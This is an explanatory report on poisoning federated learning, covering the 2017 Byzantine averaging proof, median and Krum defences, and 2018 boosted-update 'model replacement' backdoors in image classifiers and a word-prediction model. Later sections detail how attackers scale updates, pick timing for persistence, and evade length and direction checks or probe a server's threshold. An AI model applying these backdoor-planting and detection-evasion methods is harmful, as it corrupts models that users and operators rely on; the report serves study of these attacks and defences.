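# Model poisoning in federated learning by boosted updates, and how it differs from data poisoning

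## Federated averaging and the two kinds of poisoning

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. A central server holds the model, and the owners (the clients) train copies of it on their own machines and send back only the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind. A keyboard predicts the next word best when its model is trained on what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages. Google now trains the models behind its Gboard keyboard this way, and Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) counted more than 30. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, name Apple and Meta as other companies with production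 systems.

In federated averaging, every client helps train the model that all clients receive, and some clients may be hostile. Poisoning means using a client to corrupt that model. An attacker can do this through the data the client trains on (data poisoning) or the update it sends (model poisoning). Much of the research since 2017 examines how much an attacker gains by controlling the update and not just the data.

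### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks a sample of the available clients. A phone usually counts as available when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends each selected client the current model and a training program, which the client runs on its own data. The server then combines the results and uses them to update the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for a typical application on phones of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days.

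Each client trains locally by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, finds the small change to the parameters that would most reduce the error, makes that change and repeats. The protocol fixes the step size, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. In the simplest version, each client takes a single step over all its data, and the weighted average of those steps equals the step that one computer with all the data would have taken. McMahan and colleagues let the clients take many steps before reporting, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

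The average of several separately trained networks can be a very bad network, so it isn't obvious that federated averaging should work. In a test on handwritten digits, averaging two networks trained from different random starting points gave a poor network, but averaging two trained from the same starting point gave a network better than either. Federated averaging starts all clients in a round from the same point, the current global model.

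Now the notation. Let w be the parameters of the global model at the start of the round, written as one long vector. Let K be the number of clients in the round, and let Δ_i be the update of client i, meaning its locally trained parameters minus w. The new global model is

w' = w + η (α_1 Δ_1 + α_2 Δ_2 + … + α_K Δ_K), or in short w' = w + η Σ α_i Δ_i.

The weights α_i sum to 1, and usually α_i is client i's share of the training examples in the round. The server learning rate η sets how far the model moves. With η = 1, the new model is the weighted mean of the clients' models.

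*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same formula. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) instead divides the sum by the number of all enrolled clients, so its learning rate is on a different scale. Its image experiments enrolled 100 clients, selected 10 per round and used a learning rate of 1, which corresponds to η = 0.1 here.

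With 100 equally weighted clients and η = 1, each client moves the model by a hundredth of its own update. A client can gain more influence by boosting, which means multiplying its update by a factor λ greater than 1 before sending it. A 2017 proof showed that a single client can control the average, because the formula puts no limit on the length of Δ_i. The obvious countermeasure is norm clipping, in which the server sets a limit τ and multiplies any update longer than τ by τ/‖Δ_i‖ to reduce its length to τ.

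### What the server cannot see

The server receives an update and perhaps a count of training examples. Training happens on the client's machine, and the examples never leave it, which is the purpose of the method. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that existing frameworks do not verify that a client trained correctly. An unusual update is also weak evidence of poisoning, because honest updates differ when people's data differ, and the operator wants to learn from that variety.

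Privacy is a reason to show the server even less. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) explain in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that a single update can reveal which words a person recently typed. A language model commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and training changes that parameter only if the word occurs in the client's text. The server only needs the sum of the updates, so they propose a protocol that reveals only the sum.

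Clients can hide their updates from the server with random masks that cancel when the updates are added together. Suppose that client A holds the number 5 and client B holds 7, that all arithmetic wraps around at 100, and that the two have secretly agreed on the random number 40. A adds it and sends 45. B subtracts it and sends 67 (7 minus 40, wrapped around). The server can't work out either original number, but the two it receives add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the true sum. In the full protocol, every pair of clients shares a mask the same length as the update. Clients also exchange encrypted fragments of their secrets so that the server can still recover the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out. The added communication is modest. With about 1,000 clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

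All of this protects clients from the server. In each threat model that Bonawitz and colleagues consider, the clients follow the protocol honestly. A dishonest client can enter a value many times larger than any honest one, because the range of allowed numbers must be wide enough to hold the sum of everybody's inputs, and the server sees only a random-looking number. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, since the server can neither spot a bad update nor trace it to its sender. Avent and colleagues treat this as a general tension between privacy and robustness.

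Besides cryptography, *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) mentions trusted execution environments as a way to hide individual updates. These are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read, and they could change the poisoning problem more than masks do. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a training system built on such hardware and notes that earlier systems were limited by having to compute gradients on the device. If the sealed hardware instead computed the gradients from examples that clients upload in encrypted form, a compromised client could not choose its update and could only poison its data.

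### Phones and organisations

An attacker's position is quite different in cross-device and cross-silo federated systems. Cross-device systems have thousands to billions of clients, mostly phones, and use a small fraction of them in any round. Cross-silo systems have between 2 and about 100 clients, all organisations such as hospitals or banks, and normally use every client in every round.

In a system with ten million phones and 1,000 clients per round, which Sun and colleagues regard as realistic numbers, a compromised phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in a given round. Over 1,000 rounds, it has about a one in ten chance of taking part at all, and its update has a weight of about a thousandth when it does. A compromised hospital in a group of ten is in every round with a weight of about a tenth, so the attacker can see the new model after each attempt and adjust the next one.

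In a cross-silo system, the server can also identify each client and keep a history of its behaviour. In a cross-device system, as Avent and colleagues describe it, the server uses no client identifiers and deals mostly with new clients, so it cannot use past behaviour to detect a repeat offender. Organisations in a cross-silo system are also bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. For that reason, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, think model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk there.

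### Data poisoning and model poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker alters a client's training data, for example by typing the same odd sentence into a phone's keyboard a few hundred times. The client then trains on that data and sends its update as the protocol prescribes. In model poisoning, the attacker chooses the update that the client sends, whether or not any training data could have produced it. The attacker normally has to break into the device or its software to do this, although Avent and colleagues note that intercepting and changing the update on its way to the server has the same effect.

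According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker with full control of a client controls its data, its local training settings and the weights it submits, and can change all of these from round to round. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that attackers also differ in what they know. A phone keeps the model being trained separate from the model it uses for predictions, so someone who only uses the phone learns nothing about the model being trained.

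| What the attacker controls or knows | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and labels | Yes | Yes |
| Local settings (step size, passes over the data, loss function) | No | Yes |
| The update sent | Only through the data | Any vector at all |
| Changes from round to round | Possible, but usually blind | Yes, in response to each new model |
| The current global model | Usually unknown | Known whenever the server selects the client |

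Authors apply the second row inconsistently. An attacker who trains on bad data for six passes when the protocol specifies two is no longer doing data poisoning in the strict sense. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes direct changes to the learning process as model poisoning. Yet the "naive approach" that Bagdasaryan and colleagues use as their data-poisoning baseline lets the attacker change the step size and the number of passes. Comparisons of the two kinds of attack have mostly found that poisoned data has less effect than boosted updates, but the results depend a little on where authors draw this line.

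Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because any poisoned dataset leads to some update, and an attacker who controls the update could send that one. But some updates can't be produced by any dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the toy example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. Its gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so no data can make an honest client report a gradient of 50, but a client that picks its own update can report any value. It is much harder to say how much this matters for real networks. In 2019 Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal result showing it. They also saw an advantage for data poisoning, since an attacker may be able to reach far more clients through their data than through their software.

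Data poisoning and model poisoning can be combined, and boosted attacks usually combine them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues train a model on a mixture of normal and malicious examples (20 malicious images in each batch of 64) and then scale up the resulting update. The survey by Raj P V and colleagues describes attackers who train a generative model to imitate other clients' data, make poisoned examples from its output and then scale the update. These attacks use poisoned data to train the model in the malicious behavior, and scale the update so that the behavior remains after averaging.

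Other attacks involve no malicious examples. In distributed systems theory, a Byzantine client can send anything, including random numbers. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a more careful method called Little Is Enough. It takes the mean of some honest updates and shifts every coordinate by a multiple of that coordinate's standard deviation. The attacker aims for an update that looks ordinary but still does damage.

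### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack changes the output on chosen inputs while overall accuracy stays high. For example, Sun and colleagues tried to make a digit classifier read the sevens of particular writers as ones. A backdoor is a targeted change that applies to every input with some chosen feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds, and made a word predictor complete a sentence about pasta from Astoria with the word "delicious". They call these semantic backdoors because the trigger is part of the scene or text itself, so the attacker doesn't have to modify the input later. With a pixel-pattern backdoor, the attacker has to add a special mark to each image they want misclassified.

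Avent and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish them. The boundary with untargeted attacks is also unclear, because a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every input ruins the model for everyone.

To plant a backdoor, attackers in practice need examples of the trigger labeled with the wrong answer, so even a boosted backdoor attack generally includes some data poisoning. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need these examples.

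The attacker's goal also affects the chance of getting caught. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect, because performance on the main task visibly falls. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, in effect, that this depends on the size of the fall. If poisoning holds a model to between 78% and 82% accuracy when it should have reached 85%, the operator, who has never seen the clean version, may well assume the lower figure is the best available. That seems right for small losses, so operators have reason to worry about attacks much milder than the total breakdown that the Byzantine literature began with.

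## 2017: one unbounded update can control an average

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one Byzantine client, meaning one that can send anything at all, can control an average, so averaging cannot tolerate even one. They were studying how many failures the usual training method could survive, since a large training job can run on thousands of processors and some of them will crash, stall or miscalculate. Their definition of failure covers every kind of fault, including sabotage. The published version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists attackers as a possible cause alongside software bugs and network delays.

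Chen, Su and Xu (2017) made the same observation in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, with federated learning in mind. They were concerned with phones, which an outsider can reprogram more easily than a machine in a guarded data centre.

### The proof

The result covers every rule that combines the updates linearly, where the server multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds the products. Federated averaging is one of these rules. In the original setting, each client sends the gradient from a single training step and the server subtracts it, but the proof doesn't depend on what the vectors represent, so it also applies to updates.

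Suppose an attacker controls client m and wants this round to change the global model by T, which can be any vector. Let S be the weighted sum of everyone else's updates, that is, the sum of α_i Δ_i over all clients except m. The attacker sends

Δ_m = (T/η − S) / α_m.

The server multiplies this by α_m and gets T/η − S. Adding the other clients' S leaves T/η, and multiplying by η gives T.

Suppose ten equally weighted clients train a model with a single parameter, and η = 1. Nine honest clients each send +0.1, and the attacker wants the parameter to change by −1.0. The honest updates sum to 0.9 and contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the average, so the attacker must send (−1.0 − 0.09)/0.1 = −10.9. The server then computes 0.1 × (0.9 − 10.9) = −1.0.

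Most of that −10.9 makes up for dilution. The attacker's update counts for only a tenth of the average, so changing the parameter by −1.0 takes −10, and the remaining −0.9 cancels the nine honest updates. The attacker's update is therefore 109 times as large as an honest one. If the tenth client had instead trained on poisoned data and sent an update of −0.1, as large as the others but in the opposite direction, the parameter would have changed by +0.08 instead of +0.1.

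A small weight does not prevent the attack. With 1,000 clients in the round, the attacker needs to send −1,099.9, which is no harder than sending a smaller number. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which client is malicious. Chen and colleagues add that averaging a random subset of the updates doesn't help either, because they assume the attacker knows the server's random choices.

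### What the attacker needs

To hit T exactly, the attacker must know S. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients see every other client's vector before choosing their own, know the server's rule and can work together. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker know all the training data in the system. These assumptions are sensible for proving a defence safe against the worst case, but they give the attacker more knowledge than it would usually have. A hacked phone sees the global model and its own data, and normally nothing from other phones. However, the attacker needs only the weighted sum of the other clients' updates, not the individual updates, and the boosting attacks of 2018 either ignore or estimate that sum.

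The proof also assumes that Δ_m can be any size. It does not hold under norm clipping, because a rule that shortens long updates is no longer linear.

The client also has to take part in the round. This is certain in a data centre, where every machine reports every round, but unlikely for any one phone in a large cross-device system.

### What happens after the round

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that a single Byzantine client can prevent training from converging. This is true of a client that takes part in every round, since it can keep undoing the honest clients' progress. The proof gives no reason to expect lasting damage from a client that attacks once and leaves.

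In the running example, the honest clients start the next round from a parameter that is 1.1 lower than it would have been without the attack (−1.0 instead of +0.1), and training on their data moves it back. For strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point), Chen and colleagues note that gradient descent without Byzantine clients approaches the best model exponentially fast from any starting point, so the attack has only supplied a bad starting point. If each round removed a tenth of the remaining error, about a tenth of the damage would be left after 22 rounds. Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses and can settle in many different places, so how long the damage lasts has to be tested by experiment. Bagdasaryan and colleagues make persistence a separate goal for their attacker, who wants the backdoor to keep working for multiple rounds after the attack.

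The proof also assumes that the attacker already has the target T. Choosing a target is trivial when there is one parameter and the aim is to make it wrong. But an attacker who wants the model to label green cars as birds, and otherwise behave as before, has to find suitable values for millions of parameters. The proof doesn't show how to find them, which is why backdoor attacks still need poisoned examples.

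For an untargeted attack, T is easy to choose. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) describes an "omniscient" attacker who sums everyone's gradients and sends a large negative multiple of the sum. The model then takes a big step in the direction that makes it worse.

### The coordinate-wise median

Since every linear rule fails, a defence has to be non-linear. The simplest candidate is the coordinate-wise median, analysed by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* and by Xie and colleagues. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of clients is even. It then applies the vector of these medians to the model.

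In the running example, the server sorts −10.9 and nine copies of +0.1. The middle two values are both +0.1, so the median is +0.1 and the parameter changes by that amount. If the attacker sends minus a million instead, the result is the same, so boosting gains nothing. This is because the median depends on the order of the values, and the attacker's value is already the lowest. As long as fewer than half of the values for a parameter are bad, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values, so ten clients can include up to four bad ones.

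The example makes the median look more robust than it usually is, because the honest clients agree perfectly. Suppose instead that they send −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and so on up to +0.5, which still averages +0.1. One very low value from the attacker now shifts the median from +0.1 to +0.05. How much the honest clients disagree limits how far the attacker can move the median.

Some influence of this kind is unavoidable. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) measures a rule by how far its output can stray from the average of the honest inputs, as a multiple of the largest distance between two honest inputs. If the honest inputs are identical, any rule with a finite multiple must return that input, which is why the median gives +0.1 in the simple example. If they differ, no rule can guarantee a multiple below f/(K −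 f), where f is the number of bad clients among K. With one bad client in ten, this limit is 1/9.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a different rule, Krum, which picks one client's update and discards the rest. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

A server can defend against one attacker, but not two, by choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, on the theory that the most central update is probably honest. Suppose that eight honest clients send +0.1 and two attackers send −9.8 and −1.0. The −9.8 update pulls the average of all ten to exactly −1.0, which matches the other attacker's update. The average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to the updates (here 87.1, against 99.2 for an honest update), so the server picks −1.0.

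Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. The server assumes that at most f of the K clients in the round are bad. For each update Δ_i, it finds the K − f − 2 other updates closest to it and computes the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖², summed over those nearest updates only.

The server then applies the update with the lowest score. With the two attackers above, K = 10 and f = 2, so each score uses the six nearest updates. Each honest update is identical to seven others and scores 0. The six updates nearest to −1.0 are all honest and lie at a distance of 1.1, so its score is 6 × 1.21 = 7.26. With the single attacker who sends −10.9, f = 1 and each score uses the seven nearest updates. Those nearest to −10.9 are all at a distance of 11, so its score is 7 × 121 = 847. Krum returns +0.1 in both cases.

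The proof that Krum works requires 2f + 2 < K, so a group of ten can contain at most three bad clients and a group of 100 at most 48. Under this condition, the nearest neighbours of any update include at least one honest update, so attackers can't earn a low score by clustering their updates far from the honest ones. An honest update has enough other honest updates to fill its list of neighbours without including a remote one. Krum can still select a bad update, but only if it lies about as close to the honest updates as they lie to each other.

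### How good the protection is

Both rules defeat the simple attack, as early experiments showed. Xie and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 workers, 6 of which sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200. Training failed with averaging. With the coordinate-wise median, it was only slightly slower than averaging without an attack. Krum did worse than the median, but the classifier still trained. This is a weak test of a defence because random noise of that size is about the crudest attack possible.

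Yin and colleagues tested what this report calls data poisoning, rather than the unbounded updates in the 2017 proof. Their "Byzantine" machines computed gradients correctly, but on data in which each digit's label y had been changed to 9 − y. With 2 bad machines out of 40 and a simple linear classifier, accuracy under averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, and the median brought it back to 87.2%. With 1 bad machine out of 10 and a small neural network, it fell from 94.3% to 77.3%, and the median recovered only to 87.4%. Poisoned data can therefore hurt a plain average quite badly without any boosting, at least when the bad machines take part in every round and make up 5 to 10% of the total.

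The guarantees for these rules depend on conditions that federated learning tends to break. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients draw their data independently from one distribution, so that their gradients differ only by chance. They also require the true gradient to be long compared with that chance variation. By their formula, it must be about 4.8 times as long as the typical error of an honest client's estimate when one client in ten is bad, and about 9.1 times as long when three in ten are. Gradients shrink as a model approaches a good solution, so this condition eventually fails. They prove only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, and they acknowledge that attackers can exploit the noise there. Farhadkhani and colleagues later judged that the assumptions in this literature are "often violated in practice", and that defences fail as a result.

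Bagdasaryan and colleagues object to the Byzantine rules because people's phones do not hold independent samples from one distribution. They cite evidence that medians greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when clients' data differ. Krum looks even worse in this respect, because a hospital with unusual patients would send unusual updates, and Krum would hardly ever select one.

Secure aggregation is a further obstacle because the server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't take their median or measure the distances between them. As in the 2017 result, a client that can send any vector can make that sum anything it likes.

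### Convergence and targeted changes

These rules are meant to make training converge to a useful model despite bad clients. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is a different problem from stopping an attacker who also wants the model to converge, but with the attacker's chosen answers on a few inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the goal of the rules as convergence "but not integrity".

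Krum satisfies a definition from Blanchard and colleagues that requires the server's chosen update to point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, so that the loss goes down, and that limits its size. An update that mostly improves the model but also shifts it slightly towards classifying green cars as birds can meet both requirements. Convergence does not rule out a backdoor either, because a large network has many parameter settings with low loss on ordinary data, and some of them contain the backdoor. If few honest clients have pictures of green cars, their updates will do little to steer the model away from those settings.

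A targeted attacker therefore has less need for a very large update than the attacker in the 2017 proof, and can try to stay within the range that a median or Krum accepts. Bhagoji and colleagues report targeted attacks that succeed against both rules, and *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes how small changes to many parameters can get past such defences.

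## 2018: boosted updates and model replacement

The attacker in the 2017 proof must already have a target and know the sum of the other clients' updates. In 2018, two groups described attacks that require neither, Bagdasaryan and colleagues in July and Bhagoji and colleagues in November. In both attacks, a compromised client finds its target by training on bad examples, scales up the resulting update and mostly ignores the other clients' updates.

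### The boosted step

In the running example, nine of the ten clients send +0.1 and the attacker wants a change of −1.0. If the attacker sends −1.0, the parameter changes by 0.1 × (0.9 − 1.0) = −0.01, which does little more than cancel the honest clients' progress for that round. If the attacker boosts the update tenfold and sends −10, the parameter changes by 0.1 × (0.9 − 10) = −0.91.

Boosting by ten misses the target by 0.09, the honest clients' contribution to the average, but it only requires the attacker to know its own weight in that average. To compute the exact answer of −10.9, the attacker would also need to know the sum of the honest clients' updates.

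The general case works the same way. Let x be the model the attacker wants and w the current global model. The attacker sends Δ_m = λ(x − w), and the server computes

w' = w + η α_m λ (x − w) + η Σ α_i Δ_i, where the sum now covers only the other clients.

If λ = 1/(η α_m), the first two terms add up to x, so

w' = x + η Σ α_i Δ_i.

When the attacker scales its update by the full factor, the new global model is the attacker's model x plus the honest clients' contribution for that round. With a smaller scaling factor λ, the attacker moves the global model only part of the way from its current value w to x, so half the full factor moves it halfway.

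### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the attack model replacement because the honest clients' combined update is often small enough to ignore. Clients with different data may each send a large update, but once the global model is close to convergence, those updates point in different directions and mostly cancel. If five of the honest clients in the example send +0.1 and four send −0.1, the tenfold boost now changes the parameter by 0.1 × (0.1 − 10) = −0.99, almost exactly the −1 the attacker wanted.

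The attack only requires the sum of the honest updates to be small, but some later accounts assume more. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025), for example, repeats the derivation on the assumption that each honest update is close to zero, which is doubtful when clients' data differ.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the boosting factor as n/η, where n is the total number of enrolled clients and η is their own version of the learning rate. With equal weights, this equals 1/(η α_m) in the notation used here. Bhagoji and colleagues have no separate server learning rate, so their factor is 1/α_m, which is the same formula with η = 1.

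| Experiment | Clients per round | η | α_m | Full factor 1/(η α_m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan, images | 10 of 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Bagdasaryan, word prediction | 100 of 83,293 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 104 (they used 100) |
| Bhagoji, images | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The first row shows a side effect of a low server learning rate η. The attacker must multiply its update by 100 in a round with only ten clients, but the low η also shrinks the honest contribution to about a tenth of an average honest update, so it hardly matters whether the honest updates cancel out. In the word-prediction experiment, the honest contribution is about 95% of an average honest update, so the attacker depends much more on cancellation.

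If an attacker doesn't know n or η, Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the factor each round and checking how well the backdoor works in the next global model. This is practical only if the server selects the attacker repeatedly. If the server selects several compromised clients in the same round, they can split the update. In the running example, two attackers could send −5 each.

### One attacker in one round

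The image experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network with 2.7 million parameters. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. Three features served as backdoors: green paint, racing stripes, and a vertically striped wall behind the car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged the data so that only the attacker had pictures with the chosen feature. For green cars, the attacker trained on 27 pictures, and the experimenters tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three. Because all the test images came from three pictures, this was a rather narrow test of whether the model had learned to recognize green cars in general.

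The attacker also trained on 640 ordinary images, the same number as each honest client had. It made six passes over its data, while honest clients made two. Its step size started at half of theirs and was divided by ten every two passes. Small steps keep x close to w, which helps preserve accuracy on other inputs.

The word predictor had 10 million parameters and trained on Reddit posts, with each of 83,293 users acting as a client. Its attacker trained on 1,000 sentences. The attacker replaced the ends of normal passages with the trigger sentence and scored the model only on that sentence's last word, whereas ordinary training scores it on every word. This taught the model to complete the trigger sentence with that word in many different contexts and changed little else. The attacker's step size was a tenth of the one honest clients used.

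The experimenters ran five clean rounds, then one round in which a single attacker multiplied its update by 100, then 95 more clean rounds. Backdoor accuracy immediately jumped to almost 100% in both tasks, and accuracy on the main task did not drop. The same poisoned training without the boost did not plant the backdoor in one round.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of the factor more cleanly in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). They tested pixel-pattern backdoors on four image datasets, with 10 of 100 clients per round and one attacker who took part once, after the model had converged. Average backdoor accuracy ranged from 0.07% to 2.69% with a factor of 1, and was about 99% or higher on every dataset with a factor of 100. Two of the datasets have identical results to the second decimal for all eight triggers, so one of those rows is probably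 a copying error, but the difference between the two factors is too large for this to change the conclusion.

An attacker can plant several backdoors at once. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a single update to plant backdoors for ten trigger sentences, and the global model reached at least 90% accuracy on each while its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. Adding more backdoors made the update vector longer. They also planted a pixel-pattern backdoor, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images, or 40% of the training set, to stop the model from labelling nearly everything as a bird. One client in 100 would normally hold far fewer.

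### Smaller and larger factors

The full factor guarantees replacement, but an attacker can often succeed with a smaller one. In the word-prediction task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found high backdoor accuracy at factors below 100, and the smaller updates were also less conspicuous. This makes sense if the backdoor starts working before the global model has moved all the way from w to x.

They also report that a factor well above 100 did not break the global model, so the attacker does not have to choose the factor precisely. Later work shows that this does not always hold. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), where several malicious clients each plant part of a trigger, very large factors on CIFAR-10 reduced backdoor accuracy to 0% and main-task accuracy to 10%, which is what random guessing gives with ten classes. Both recovered after further training, but recovery took longer with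 larger factors.

The difference may be due to the distance between x and w. Doubling the full factor makes the global model overshoot x by the distance from w to x. The overshoot may be harmless when the attacker has made a small change to a few word associations. A larger change to an image classifier allows less error in the factor.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Training by honest clients after the attack gradually changes the parameters that encode the backdoor, even if none of those clients has data related to it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where a network trained on a new task loses the ability to do an old one.

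How fast a backdoor fades depends heavily on its trigger. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, perhaps because green cars look more like honest clients' images. A backdoor that completed a common opening such as "like driving" with the fairly rare word "Jeep" faded sooner than one that gave an unusual opening a common ending. Even so, the Jeep backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds.

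The accuracy of the image backdoors dropped soon after the attack, then rose again without further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker's small training steps find a backdoored model very close to the old global model, surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps that quickly move the model away from that point, but the attack has already pushed it in a direction where later training tends to find the backdoor again. The word predictor's backdoor accuracy showed no such dip. About 94% of its parameters are word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word), and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text, so the parameters behind a rare trigger barely change.

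Nguyen and colleagues saw the same dip and recovery on CIFAR-10, where backdoor accuracy was back to nearly 70% after 100 rounds. On their other three datasets, it fell to almost zero. The recovery may therefore be specific to CIFAR-10, which matters because the literature uses that dataset so much.

The timing of an attack also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the word predictor for 10,000 rounds and launched single attacks at different points. Backdoors from the very early rounds soon disappeared, because honest clients were all learning the same common patterns and their combined update was large. Backdoors added after round 1,000 tended to stay for a long time. A client can't choose when the server selects it, but a compromised one can behave honestly until the model is nearly finished.

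### Explicit and implicit boosting

Bhagoji and colleagues started with a smaller aim, which was to make the model misclassify one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker. The images come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. Ten clients, one of them the attacker, hold similar data and all take part in every round.

In explicit boosting, the attacker trains on the sandal with the wrong label for five steps, subtracts the global model's weights from the result, and multiplies the difference by λ = 1/α_m = 10. The global model gave the wrong label with confidence 0.63 in round 2, 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4. It still converged to good accuracy on other images.

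In implicit boosting, the attacker trains its update Δ_m directly and measures the loss at the predicted global model, w + α_m Δ_m, so that training finds the boost by itself. This works in principle but is very slow. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the model and s the step size. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to Δ_m is only α_m g, so one step of plain gradient descent changes Δ_m by −s α_m g. The server multiplies Δ_m by α_m, so the step moves the predicted global model by −s α_m² g. With ten clients, that is a hundredth of an ordinary training step.

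In the experiment, implicit boosting took about 2,000 steps per round on average, roughly four times as long as an honest client needs, and produced the wrong label in only 4 of 10 rounds. Bhagoji and colleagues add that a server might drop a client that always reports late. Explicit boosting avoids the delay because the attacker trains at normal speed and multiplies the update once at the end.

An attacker that takes part in every round can also estimate the honest clients' next updates by subtracting its own contribution from the last change in the global model and assuming that the other clients will make the same change again. One use of this estimate is to start training from where the honest clients will probably have moved the model. This raised the confidence in round 2 from 0.63 to 0.82.

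The other method is to train as before and then subtract λ times the estimate from the update. In the running example, this turns −10 into −10.9, the exact answer from the 2017 proof. But this method worked worse than no correction, and it also hurt the global model's convergence. A likely reason is that an attacker who cancels the honest updates in every round also cancels the training that makes the model useful. Exact control of the average is therefore more helpful to an attacker who wants to ruin the model than to one who needs the other clients to keep improving it.

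### Looking ordinary

A server that inspects individual updates can easily spot one that is 10 or 100 times its natural size. Secure aggregation prevents this inspection, and standard federated averaging doesn't include it even when the server can see individual updates. Both groups nevertheless prepared for such inspection by adding a penalty to the attacker's training loss.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their version constrain-and-scale. The attacker minimises

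a × (error on ordinary and backdoor examples) + (1 − a) × (how unusual the model looks),

and then boosts the result. The second term can be any measure that the server's detector uses, which they assume the attacker knows. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between a strong backdoor and a discreet one. If the server compares the direction of each submitted model with that of the current global model, for example, the attacker penalises a difference in direction.

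When the server checks only the length of the update, a simpler method called train-and-scale is enough. The attacker trains without a penalty, then boosts the update x − w by λ = S/‖x − w‖, where S is the largest length the server will accept. Suppose x − w has length 2, the server accepts lengths up to 50, and full replacement needs a factor of 100. The attacker can boost by a factor of 25, which moves the global model a quarter of the way to x. Train-and-scale beat constrain-and-scale against a length check, because unrestricted training puts more of the update into the parameters that matter most to the backdoor. Constrain-and-scale did better against the check on direction.

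The server may keep S secret, but an attacker with several clients can estimate it by having one send longer and longer updates until the server bans that client. The attacker can also train a few models honestly on its own data and measure the length of their updates, since S can't be much lower than that if the server is to keep most honest clients.

Keeping the updates inconspicuous weakens the backdoor. With five compromised clients among the 100 in a round, the attacker could split the boost between them, keep every update within the normal range and reach 50% backdoor accuracy, compared with nearly 100% for one unrestricted client. The length of the update needed also depends on the backdoor's wording. With a boost factor of 80, teaching the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Changing "is" to "tastes" halved this to 26.7, while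 changing "delicious" to the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5.

A server could instead test each client's model for accuracy. This did not work for images, because honest clients with lopsided data often fail the test too. Over 100 rounds starting from a global model with 91% accuracy, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model that did no better than guessing.

Bhagoji and colleagues add two terms to the attacker's training objective. The first is the loss on the attacker's ordinary data, which keeps its model accurate. The second penalises distance from the average honest update of the previous round. They boost only the term that trains the model to predict the wrong label. Without the two added terms, the attacker's model never came within 10% of the global model's accuracy, so a server with that threshold would have rejected it every time. With them, it passed in 10 of 15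 rounds.

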